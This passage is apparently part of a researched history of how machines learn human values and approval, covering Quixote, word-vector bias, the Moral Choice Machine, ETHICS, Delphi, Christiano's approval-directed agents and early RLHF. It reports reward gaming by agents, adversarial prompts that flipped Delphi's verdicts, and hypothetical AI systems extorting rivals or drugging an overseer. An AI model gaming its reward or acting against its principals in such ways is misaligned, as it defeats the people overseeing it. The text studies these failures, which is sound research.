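2. The resulting model wrote two answers, A and B, to each request. A language model read both, together with a principle, and chose between them. These choices trained a reward model, and the rest followed InstructGPT's procedure.

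The method turned text prediction into approval very directly. The judging model received the choice as a multiple-choice question, and the developers read off the probability that it gave to each option as the next piece of text. The preference for A was

P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)]

If someone asked how to get into a neighbour's wi-fi, and the judge gave a probability of 0.72 to the answer that declined and explained why and 0.08 to the one that gave instructions, the reward model learned a preference of 0.9 for declining. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, but the language model supplied those for harmlessness.

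Training on AI feedback has since become common. In December 2024 OpenAI described a method called deliberative alignment, in which a judging model uses the company's safety rules to score answers during reinforcement learning. When Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

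This strongly supports the claim that machines would represent human approval in a usable form, because developers now use such representations routinely. Drexler's models would predict what people in general approve of, while these judges apply principles that a company has chosen. He also seems to have expected engineers to build approval models for the purpose, but the ability to judge came largely from pretraining, and developers only had to prompt models to use it.

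A judge also has to be more reliable when it is used as a training target than when it is used to check plans, since training can over-optimise any reward model. A second judge may not catch the first one's errors. Strimling and colleagues found that when one model rated a scenario too high or too low, models from other companies tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60.

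### Separate services and general agents

Approval models were a small part of Drexler's report. Its main thesis was that advanced AI would consist of many separate services, each with a limited task, including the service of developing new services. His main example was a translation system, which might benefit from knowing all of chemistry, history and psychology but would use that knowledge only to translate. Drexler saw no compelling value in a single general system that pursues goals in the world, although he accepted that people would want some systems that plan and act.

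Developers instead built general models. The same model now translates, writes software and evaluates other models' answers, and companies sell it as an agent that can work on a task for hours. Drexler underestimated how much cheaper and more convenient it would be to train one system on everything than to build a separate one for each job.

Drexler correctly predicted that machine learning advanced enough to model approval would come before advanced agents. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-3 already showed some promise at predicting moral judgments in 2020, when no language model could reliably book a train ticket.

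The approval model doesn't depend on the rest of the thesis, since Drexler meant it to guide agents as well as services. But general models weaken a safeguard in his design, which was to use separate systems to make plans and to judge them. When a company uses closely related models for both jobs, the model that judges a plan is likely to miss the same problems as the model that made it. Drexler's remedy was to have systems with different designs and training check one another. That is harder when the leading companies all train their models on much the same text.

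## Early experiments in extracting morals from stories and text, 2016 to 2020

When Russell said that machines would learn from everything people had written about one another's behaviour, no machine could read well enough to do it. A few research groups tried anyway, using programs much weaker than the task required. They soon met the main objection to learning morals from text. People write down their prejudices and crimes as well as their morals, and they often describe behaviour without endorsing it.

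### Quixote and the pharmacy

In February 2016 Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, presented a system called Quixote, named after the character who takes his values from tales of knights. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, they hypothesized that an AI able to read and understand stories could learn a culture's unstated values. In an interview for Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), Riedl imagined giving a computer all of a society's fiction and having it work out the values behind those stories.

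The working system needed far simpler material. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, started from 60 short stories by crowd workers, people who do small tasks online for pay. The workers had to use simple sentences with one verb and no pronouns. Quixote turned such stories into behaviour in four steps:

1. The program groups sentences with similar meanings into events, so that "John left the bank" and "John ran out of the bank" count as the same event. It discards sentences that fit no group.

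2. It compares the events in pairs. If one has to come before another, it records the order, and if two never occur in the same story, it records that they exclude each other. The result is a plot graph, a map of the sequences of events that count as acceptable.

3. It expands the graph into a tree, in which each path from the root to the end of a branch is one complete story.

4. An agent, here a program that acts in a simulated world, learns by trial and error. It earns a reward when it does something that matches the next event on its path through the tree, and loses a point when it does anything else.

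If walking into a bank always earned a reward, the agent could walk in and out forever to collect more. The tree prevents this. The agent keeps track of its place in the tree, so each event earns a reward only once.

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, applied steps 3 and 4 to an agent that has to fetch medicine. Its world was a grid with five locations: a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent could buy strong drugs with money and a prescription or weak drugs with money alone, and it could also steal them. The rewards were:

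Next event in a story: 10 × the share of stories that contain the event

Anything else: −1

Suppose that a thief can leave home, take the drugs and get back in 12 steps, while an honest trip takes 30. If every step costs a point and nothing earns one, the thief scores −12 and the honest agent −30, so the agent learns to steal. Now add the story rewards. The honest trip includes eight story events, such as withdrawing money and getting a prescription, and suppose these are worth 7.5 points each on average. The thief earns 10 points for leaving the house, which happens in every story, and nothing after that, because no story goes straight from the house to the pharmacy. The totals are:

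Honest trip: 8 × 7.5 − 22 = 38

Theft: 10 − 11 = −1

After 200,000 practice runs, the real agent went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money, bought the strong drugs and went home. When the medical examination failed, as it did a quarter of the time, the agent tried the doctor's office. If that failed too, as it would in one run out of 16, the agent bought the weak drugs.

Harrison and Riedl did by hand the work of drawing the pharmacy's plot graph and matching its events to the simulated world, so the experiment tested the rewards but not the ability to read stories. The graph allowed 213 stories, all about the same errand.

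Riedl said that Quixote had not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after imitating its stories. The rewards make the difference clear, since the agent loses one point for theft, the same as for a step in the wrong direction. In the magazine article *Designing a Moral Machine*, Keats reports that Riedl's AI also committed "Robin Hood crimes", stealing medicine when the need was urgent and money was short. Keats compares this to the human capacity to break rules for higher moral ends. A simpler explanation is that the penalty for theft was small, and theft was the quickest way to finish once the honest route was closed.

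### A robber who learned from stories

The 60 crowd-written stories were about a bank robbery, and their two main characters were John the robber and Sally the teller. The simulated bank allowed 97 actions. Harrison and Riedl first trained agents without stories. When they rewarded an agent simply for reaching an ending, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he took anything. When they rewarded it for getting John out with the money, he opened the cash register himself and left without speaking to anyone.

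With the stories, and with the researchers matching story events to actions by hand, the characters acted out a robbery much as the crowd workers had described one, so the experiment succeeded by its own standard. Quixote learned how people expect an episode to go. The same method that kept one agent from stealing medicine had taught another to rob a bank, and the only moral difference was in the stories people chose to supply.

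The program was also fragile when matching story sentences to the names of available actions. It compared them using word vectors and treated them as the same if their similarity passed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8 or 0.7, the agent behaved sensibly, though at 0.8 the police dropped out of the story. At 0.6, the program matched sentences to barely related actions, and John earned reward for several different plot events by repeatedly showing Sally his gun.

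Ira Flatow, the host of Science Friday, raised the worry that a robot that learned from television would conclude that life is about shooting. Riedl answered that machine learning picks out whatever is most common, and that the most common behaviour across a whole society's fiction tends to reflect what the society values. He also said that villains in stories come to a bad end, so a learner could see which behaviour leads there.

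The second answer is much better than the first. Murder is very common in crime novels, even though readers disapprove of it. But to learn from the villain's bad end, a program has to work out who the villain is and why he ended up in prison. Quixote could not do this, and Riedl said his group was only starting to look at collections of children's stories.

*Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) made the task easier by using *Goofus & Gallant*, a feature in an American children's magazine in which Goofus behaves badly and Gallant behaves well. A learner can therefore tell from the names which behaviour the writer approves of, which is rarely possible with other stories.

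### Prejudice in the distances between words

Other researchers looked for values in text that nobody had written for a machine. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, April 2017) tested word vectors that the program GloVe had produced from 840 billion words of web pages. GloVe gives each word a vector, a list of 300 numbers based on which other words occur within ten words of it.

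They modelled their method on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words. Most people are quicker when they have to pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round. Caliskan and her colleagues replaced reaction time with the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A word's score is its average cosine with a set of pleasant words minus its average cosine with a set of unpleasant ones.

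The arithmetic is easy to follow with lists of two numbers. Let "love" be (3, 4), "filth" (4, −3), "rose" (4, 3) and "wasp" (5, 0). All four vectors have length 5, so the bottom of the fraction is always 25:

Rose: (12 + 12)/25 − (16 − 9)/25 = 0.96 − 0.28 = 0.68

Wasp: (15 + 0)/25 − (20 + 0)/25 = 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20

The word "rose" is closer to "love", and "wasp" is closer to "filth". Caliskan and her colleagues tested this pattern with 25 flowers, 25 insects, 25 pleasant words and 25 unpleasant words. They divided the difference between the flowers' average score and the insects' by the standard deviation of all the scores, which gives a measure that can't go much above 2. The result was 1.50 for flowers and insects, and 1.53 for musical instruments and weapons.

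The program had therefore learned from text, without any experience of wasps, that people dislike them, as Clark's argument from the data would predict. But it had learned other attitudes just as easily, and Caliskan and colleagues found every stereotype they tested for. Names common among European Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among African Americans, with a score of 1.41. Men's names were closer than women's to words about careers, with a score of 1.81.

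They connected the result on names with an earlier experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with nearly 5,000 CVs that were identical except for the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. A program that used the same word vectors to sort CVs might repeat this pattern without anyone intending it.

Some of the associations were accurate. Across 50 occupations, the closeness of an occupation's name to words for women had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women doing that job in the United States in 2015. This makes the problem harder, because the vectors contain a fact about who works as a nurse, a widespread liking for roses and a prejudice about names all in the same form, with nothing in the numbers to distinguish a fact from an injustice.

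In a 2016 post for Princeton CITP, *Language necessarily contains human biases*, Narayanan argued that AI trained on language will inevitably absorb its biases. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, he proposed treating biases as part of the language and deciding separately and explicitly what a machine may act on, rather than trying to clean up the language.

The experiment was strong evidence that text reflects human attitudes, but pleasantness is a poor guide to morality. Lists of unpleasant words for such tests include "cancer", "poverty" and "murder", and of these, a person can be blamed only for murder.

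### The Moral Choice Machine

A group led from the Technical University of Darmstadt tried to get from pleasantness to right and wrong. Jentzsch and colleagues introduced the Moral Choice Machine in 2019. It used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network from Google that turns a whole sentence into a list of 512 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, gave a fuller account. To score an action, the program puts it into a question and checks which answer is closer:

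score = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

If "Should I kill people?" had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with "Yes, I should" and 0.60 with "No, I should not", the score would be the difference, −0.05. The program averages this score over ten questions, including "Is it okay to…?" and "Is it polite to…?", because an action may be permitted without being polite.

Using whole sentences let the program take some account of context. Without being given a list of crimes, it scored killing time at 0.009, followed in descending order by killing a killer, killing mosquitoes, killing in general, and killing people, which scored −0.047.

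The researchers first checked the method by comparing the program's scores for 100 verbs, 50 with very pleasant associations and 50 with very unpleasant ones, with scores from Caliskan's word test. The correlation was 0.73, but the word test scores measured pleasantness, so the result doesn't show that the program's scores matched anyone's moral judgments. The unpleasant verbs included "murder" and "slander", but also "suppurate" and "exculpate". Exculpating an innocent person is good, and the word is on the list only because it often appears near words about guilt.

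Schramowski and colleagues reported the failures openly. The program scored eating animal products (−0.061) below killing people. It disapproved of eating meat and also of being vegetarian, it rated pursuing the truth slightly worse than killing people, and it was mildly in favour of torturing prisoners. They also found that they could fool it with pleasant adjectives:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
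| Harm people | −0.058 |
| Harm good people | −0.035 |
| Harm good and nice people | −0.026 |
| Harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people | 0.019 |

If anything, most people would think it worse to harm someone lovely. The adjectives had much the same effect as the word "Wonderful" had on the classifier built on OpenAI's sentiment network.

The group also retrained the encoder on old books, on news, and on a mixture of religious texts and national constitutions, to see how morals had changed. Some results were plausible. Becoming a good parent ranked near the top in news from 1987 and from 1996–97, and going to church ranked much higher in the religious texts and constitutions than in most of the other collections. But in news from 2008–09, divorcing one's wife scored worse than killing people, and in the oldest books, torturing a friend ranked among the best actions.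 Newspapers report killings every day without approving of them, and the method couldn't account for that. Some of the phrases didn't occur in the text. Smiling at a friend ranked highest in the 1987 news, though it was never mentioned there, so its score must have come from what the encoder had learned earlier or from related words.

### A moral direction in a language model

In December 2019, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, replaced the encoder with one based on BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words. This raised the correlation with the word-test scores from 0.73 to 0.88. They also found that questions about good and bad actions differed mainly along a single direction in the space of BERT's sentence vectors. A program could therefore score an action by how far its vector extended in that direction, without comparing answers.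 However, the new program gave a positive score to travelling to the United States but not to travelling to Germany, which the researchers suspected was due to the historical material in Wikipedia.

In March 2021, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues compared BERT's scores with people's moral judgments in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They asked 29 students and 234 crowd workers yes-or-no questions such as "Should I steal money?" BERT's scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the crowd workers' at 0.79. This was much better evidence than before that a language model represents ordinary moral judgments, although some individual scores were far off. On a scale from −1 to 1, BERT's score for eating meat was −0.6, compared with 0.0 from the students and 0.8 from the crowd workers.

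The researchers had found the direction using verbs they knew to be clearly good, clearly bad or neutral. When they used random verbs instead, the resulting direction had a moderate correlation with people's answers at best. The information was in the model, but the researchers needed their own knowledge of right and wrong to find it.

They also used the direction to filter GPT-2's output. As GPT-2 generated text, the filter removed candidate words that would have pulled the text's moral score below a set level. Given toxic prompts, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation 71% of the time without the filter and 29% of the time with the strictest version. This is an early case of one model's learned representation of norms controlling another model's output. However, the filter only chose among words to which GPT-2 already assigned a high probability, which is a much milder use of the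 score than training a model on it.

Schramowski and colleagues wrote that such models do not show what is actually right or wrong and should not be used for advice. They had measured what a group of writers seemed to approve of, and for BERT these were mostly people who wrote English-language books and Wikipedia articles.

### The ETHICS dataset

By 2020 researchers could put moral questions directly to language models and needed a common test. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (August 2020), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples in five areas. According to VentureBeat's *Can language models learn morality*, the data came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain and covered only uncontroversial topics.

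The commonsense questions include pairs that differ by only a few words. In one pair, the narrator shoots at either a paper target or a person 100 feet away. A model that classifies by the word "gun" alone will get one of these wrong. In another pair, someone hides either because they are playing hide and seek or because a partner has found out about an affair.

The table compares the early results, in percentages, of GPT-3 and the best of the smaller models, Google's ALBERT-xxlarge. The results come from a copy of the dataset's leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms.

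| Area | What the model has to judge | Chance | GPT-3 | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable | 6.3 | 15.2 | 59.9 |
| Deontology (duties) | Whether an excuse is reasonable, or a duty follows from a role | 6.3 | 15.9 | 64.1 |
| Virtue ethics | Which character trait a person's behaviour shows | 8.2 | 18.2 | 64.1 |
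| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it | 50 | 73.7 | 81.9 |
| Commonsense | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | 50 | 73.3 | 85.1 |

The results in the first three rows look worse than they are because the scoring is strict. Justice questions come in groups of four similar ones, and a model gets credit only if it answers all four correctly. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time, or (1/2)⁴. If mistakes were independent, GPT-3's 15.2% would mean it answered about 62% of individual questions correctly, and ALBERT's 59.9% would mean about 88%.

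ALBERT did far better than GPT-3 despite being hundreds of times smaller. The main reason is probably that ALBERT had trained on thousands of the dataset's own examples, while GPT-3 saw only a few in its prompt. GPT-3 may therefore have had relevant knowledge that a short prompt didn't bring out. RoBERTa, a Facebook model that came second to ALBERT, was also trained on the examples, but its average score fell from 68% to 44.1% on a harder set of questions.

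The moral direction in BERT is a useful comparison because it used none of the dataset's training examples. Schramowski and colleagues applied it to 966 of the commonsense pairs, and it picked the more acceptable statement 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that BERT, a model from 2018, had already learned much of what the test measures.

ETHICS has become less informative because its questions and answers have been public for six years, and newer models have probably been trained on them. Strimling and colleagues' comparison of models with the ratings of 555 people is better evidence of what recent models have learned about everyday norms.

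In the Alignment Newsletter, the researcher Rohin Shah wrote that the hope behind the ETHICS dataset was that models would first come to understand uncontroversial uses of moral principles, and developers would then train AI systems to follow them. ETHICS tested only the first step, so even a perfect score would have left the harder second step undone.

### Delphi

In October 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, the most ambitious of these projects. Delphi was a language model that gave a moral verdict on any situation visitors typed into its website. The team had trained it on 1.7 million judgments by American crowd workers, gathered from several existing datasets, including the commonsense part of ETHICS.

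Delphi handled small changes of context well. It labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save one's child as okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save one's child as wrong. Human raters agreed with 92.1% of Delphi's verdicts on test questions, and with 52.3% of GPT-3's when it was given no examples. Delphi's makers concluded that size alone does not give a language model human values. Later general models predict everyday norms well, which counts against that conclusion as a claim about what pretraining teaches.

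The public soon found errors that the test questions had not revealed, in effect playing Drexler's game of "fool the AI". Delphi answered that being a white man was more morally acceptable than being a black woman, and that people should commit genocide if it made everybody happy. The first answer repeated the kind of prejudice that Caliskan and colleagues had found in word vectors, even though Delphi had been trained on more than a million explicit moral judgments. The second showed that a few cheerful words at the end of a question could change Delphi's verdict even on genocide, just as pleasant adjectives had changed the verdicts of the Moral Choice Machine, a much less capable system.

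The journal version, published in 2025, presents Delphi as evidence that a machine can learn a great deal from people's moral judgments but will also learn their biases. It recommends combining learned judgments with explicit principles that can overrule them. Caliskan and colleagues suggested a similar system in 2017, in which one part learns from language and another receives explicit instruction in how to behave.

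## Prosaic alignment and learning from human feedback, 2016 to 2020

Quixote and Delphi each learned from a fixed collection of stories or judgments. Paul Christiano, who had argued with Cannell about inferring values from behaviour, instead wanted machines to learn from people who watch what the machine does and say whether they like it. His work led to the method OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In these early writings, he wrote much more about how to steer a capable machine than about where it would get its concepts.

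### The case for starting from current methods

In November 2016 Christiano argued that safety researchers should concentrate on "prosaic" AI, which can do what people do but doesn't depend on any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Engineers would build it from roughly the neural networks and reinforcement learning they already had, with far more computing power and a lot of adjustment. Prosaic alignment is the work of making such AI safe.

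Christiano argued that if advanced AI comes from current methods, building it will teach researchers little that they need for safety, so they can start now and shouldn't count on the problem becoming easier later. He didn't predict that AI would come this way, but he put the chance at more than 10% and thought that was enough to justify the work, partly because any other kind of AI would probably share many of the same techniques. He also thought safety work was worth more if AI came soon, in which case it was more likely to be built with current methods.

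One objection was that nobody yet knew the details, such as which network design engineers would use. Christiano replied that knowing them in advance could speed up the work by a factor of at most

1 / (probability of the most likely possibility)

If the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the one engineers use, a researcher who works on it now has a one-in-four chance of doing useful work. Knowing the design for certain would make that work at most four times as valuable. The transformer, the design behind GPT and most later language models, appeared seven months after the essay, and Christiano's method of learning from human feedback worked on it with few changes.

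He was worried because he knew of no way to make reinforcement learning carry out people's wishes instead of maximising something easy to measure. His example was a company run for profit by a powerful learning system. At first the system might sell cheaper goods, but a more capable version might also influence government policy and extort money from its rivals, even if it understood that its shareholders would object.

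Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that prosaic AI probably couldn't be made safe, and that safety would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that proving this would mean ruling out every possible method, and that no existing argument came close. He also said that if prosaic AI couldn't be made safe, people needed to know, because they would have to agree not to build it. This is a good reason to do the research, but it isn't evidence that the research will succeed.

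The essay has very little about human concepts. Christiano expected a superhuman prosaic system to learn mainly by reinforcement. He described learning to play games and did not mention learning by reading.

### Choosing actions by their predicted rating

In December 2014, when he proposed approval-directed agents, Christiano had been more explicit about what machines would understand. *Superintelligence 21*, a post from early 2015 for an online group reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, presented Christiano's idea as an alternative to giving an AI values at all. In his example, an AI called Arthur works for a man called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

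This differs from Hibbard's machine, which was meant to bring about future happiness. Suppose Arthur could make Hugh delighted with everything tomorrow by drugging him tonight. A machine that maximised Hugh's future approval might do it. An approval-directed Arthur wouldn't, because Hugh would rate the drugging very badly. The disadvantage is that Arthur can't use knowledge that Hugh can't appreciate. In chess, he picks moves that look good to Hugh, even when he could find better ones. Christiano hoped to overcome this by making the overseer more capable along with the machine.

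Hugh also has to rate carefully. Christiano imagined Arthur approaching a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while believing that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, the expected ratings are:

Cross the bridge: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

Go the long way round: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Arthur therefore drives across, accepting a 1% risk of disaster to save a few minutes. But if Hugh would rate an unnecessary detour 0.999 because it does so little harm, the detour's expected rating is slightly above 0.999, and Arthur goes around.

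Christiano doubted that working out what people approve of would be a serious problem for a machine. He thought a sophisticated AI would be good at this kind of prediction. Even a fairly weak AI, he wrote, could learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. Christiano thus forecast that machines would represent human approval four years before Drexler published his approval models, though Christiano didn't suggest learning it from books.

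He was less hopeful about shared concepts in general. In the easiest case he considered, a machine could assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language, and a program could then use it to estimate how highly Hugh would rate each action. In the hardest cases, people would have to define approval in pure mathematics or convey it through labelled examples alone. He expected reality to fall between ordinary language and mathematics, with machines sharing "some but not all of our concepts". Current language models are much closer to his easy case, and the judge in Anthropic's Constitutional AI works much like the program he sketched.

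Readers in the Bostrom group doubted that labels could teach a machine what people meant by them. One argued that if someone shouts "Friendly!" at good behaviour, the machine could just as reasonably learn to make the person shout as to behave well. Another answered that if the machine treats the word as evidence about its goal, rather than as the goal itself, it gains nothing by tricking the person into shouting, because the word is then no longer good evidence. The sceptic replied that the training data fit both interpretations. That is true as long as every label is honest, and Yudkowsky's two ways of sorting smiles present the same difficulty.

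Christiano restated the proposal in terms of reinforcement learning in a later post, *Concrete approval-directed agents*. He assumed a powerful learning algorithm was available and looked for a scalable way to control it, meaning one under which the machine would become more helpful as it became more capable.

### Trying to help and knowing how

In April 2018 Christiano defined an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do, and many researchers adopted this definition. Suppose an assistant goes out to buy apples for its owner because it believes she likes them, but she prefers oranges. Christiano would call this assistant aligned, because it is trying to do what she wants. If it learned everything about her, it would make fewer mistakes but wouldn't be more aligned.

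Christiano's definition separates representing what people want from acting on it, and applies the word "alignment" only to the acting. A machine that knows exactly which fruit a person likes, and uses this to sell her things she will regret buying, is not aligned. Christiano also expected an aligned machine to decide when to ask her which fruit she wants, by weighing how much the choice matters, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be. Those judgments require a good deal of understanding, which he left to general progress in AI.

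He admitted that "trying" was imprecise when applied to a machine. He wrote that it would be a mistake to assume that a system's motive is whatever its developers trained it to score well on. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but most people are not trying to have as many as possible.

Other researchers objected that the definition made some urgent problems look like mere questions of competence. A well-meaning machine could still corrupt people's values, for instance by giving them power faster than they could learn to use it, or by persuading them with mistaken moral arguments. Christiano still thought the distinction useful, but agreed that a definition shouldn't decide which problems matter most.

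### How a machine learns from comparisons

It is hard to give consistent marks out of ten to a robot's clumsy attempts at a somersault, and much easier to say which of two attempts is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such comparisons to train a reward model. Shane Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky about happy faces nine years earlier, was one of them. Their system ran three processes at the same time:

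1. An agent acts in a simulated world, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model currently predicts.

2. The program shows a person two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. The person says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.

3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons it has collected so far.

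The third process needs a way to get from scores to choices. Let r(A) be the sum of the rewards that the model gives to the moments in clip A. The model's probability that a person will prefer A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

which is the same as

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

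Suppose the robot turns most of the way over in clip A, which scores 3, and falls on its face in clip B, which scores 1. The difference is 2, so the model's predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The training error is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. The error is 0.13 if she picks A and 2.13 if she picks B. If she picks B, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

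People also sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is obviously better, so the researchers assumed that a tenth of the answers were random. This lowers the prediction in this example to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.84. Without this adjustment, one mistake on an easy pair could badly distort the scores.

### Backflips and Atari games

The researchers first used tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on about 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the real score. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the game's own points. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because people found the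 short clips confusing.

The researchers then taught behaviours that nobody had a way to score. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a researcher's time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. It isn't clear how anyone would write a formula that rewards a good backflip, so this was strong evidence that people could use the method to train a network to do something they could recognise but not define.

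The feedback had to continue during training. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. Hibbard had given up his fixed happiness recogniser in 2004 for a related reason.

These networks started with no information about people and learned what a good backflip looks like only from the clips and comparisons. People can judge a backflip in two seconds, but judging whether advice to a grieving friend is kind requires a great deal of knowledge about people. Teaching a reward model all of that from scratch would take an enormous number of comparisons.

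### Leike's assumption that machines can learn intentions

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned the method into a research programme. Most of them, including Legg, worked at DeepMind. Their more important assumption here was that machines can learn users' intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". They reasoned that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning had already done well with vague concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when given enough labelled examples. Their other assumption was that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it.

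They argued that a suitable reward must exist whenever there is some way for the machine to behave well. One could list every possible history of the machine's actions that its user would be happy with, and reward the machine only while its history is on the list. But as they acknowledged, this leaves open whether a network could learn such a reward from a reasonable amount of data, a question Yudkowsky had raised ten years earlier with his counting argument.

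Leike and colleagues suggested that a machine that had become effective at a broad range of real tasks might already have learned concepts such as fairness, cooperation and what other people are thinking. Explaining to it what people want could then take much less effort than teaching those concepts from scratch. This is close to how post-training later worked, but they introduced the idea with "it is possible". They also noted that networks can make bizarre mistakes that no person would make, so a machine might also need the right inductive bias.

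They also considered existing human text and video. Most of it has no labels that a reward model could use directly, but they thought it contained a lot of useful information about people's intentions, and cited Riedl and Harrison's work on stories. They suggested either annotating it by hand or learning from it without labels, for instance by unsupervised pretraining. For the first option they even estimated a price. The longer films listed on the Internet Movie Database run for about 500,000 hours, so if each hour took ten hours to annotate at $10 an hour, the cost would be

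500,000 × 10 × $10 = $50 million

Developers later relied mainly on the second option, pretraining, and used text far more than film. Leike and colleagues had given pretraining only half a sentence in a long list of approaches, five months after OpenAI released the first GPT.

They gave more space to language as a way for people to give instructions. They pointed out that telling a machine you want coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making coffee at eight for several days while it works out what you want. They also hoped that a reward model that used language internally would generalise in ways people could predict.

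For tasks that people can't easily judge, they proposed using machines trained in this way to help train the next machine. A person judging a fantasy novel, for example, could use one assistant to summarise the plot and another to check the characters' development. They left open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow or shrink from one stage to the next.

In February 2020, *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* described a small test of Leike and colleagues' suggestion that agents might already have learned something about human preferences. It reported that agents trained by reinforcement learning in simple simulated worlds had learned about the preferences of the simulated humans around them. A program that drew on what the agents had learned needed less data to predict those preferences. The result supports the suggestion, but only in worlds far simpler than ours, and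 the researchers had not yet trained an agent to act on the predictions.

### Applying the method to GPT-2

In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, used human comparisons to fine-tune pretrained language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They chose language because people often express complicated information about values in words. They also expected that people would need language to tell machines what they wanted in the real world, and that machines would need it to explain themselves.

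They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, both as the model to be trained and as the starting point for the reward model. Their reason for the second use was that a reward model for text has to understand language. The backflip's reward model had been trained from scratch, but this one started with what GPT-2 had learned from millions of web pages, so the human comparisons only had to teach it which text people preferred.

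The training also had to stop the model from writing nonsense that happened to score well. For a prompt x and a continuation y, the researchers used the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the continuation, ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1, and the task is to continue a story cheerfully. A natural, cheerful sentence scores 2.0 and has become 20 times as likely as it was under GPT-2. The word "happy" repeated 20 times scores 2.5 but has become a million times as likely. The totals are:

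Cheerful sentence: 2.0 − 0.1 × log 20 = 1.70

Repeated "happy": 2.5 − 0.1 × log 1,000,000 = 1.12

The cheerful sentence gets the higher overall score, even though the reward model on its own scores the repeated word higher. Pretraining therefore gives the reward model its knowledge of language and also gives the trained model a standard of ordinary writing to stay close to.

People compared four continuations at a time and picked the best. After 5,000 of these choices, judges preferred the trained model's cheerful continuations to GPT-2's 88% of the time, and its vividly descriptive ones 86% of the time. Training on 20,000 choices instead made almost no difference. In one story, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station, and the trained model has the constable smile and look pleased to see them.

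The researchers also trained a model to score well on a classifier of Amazon reviews, as a cheaper substitute for human judgment. People preferred story continuations from the model trained on human choices to those from the classifier-trained model 77% of the time. The classifier had learned a similar concept, but it was a poor replacement for asking people because a story can be happy in ways that a favourable product review is not.

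### Copied summaries and a reversed reward

Summarising was harder. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human choices for each of two tasks, summarising news articles and Reddit posts, but the trained models mostly learned to copy. They copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. The models were somewhat selective about what they copied, and usually skipped openings such as "hi" or "hello".

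Judges preferred these copied summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% for Reddit and 84% to 16% for news. Yet they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text, which a simple program can extract, to the model's summary.

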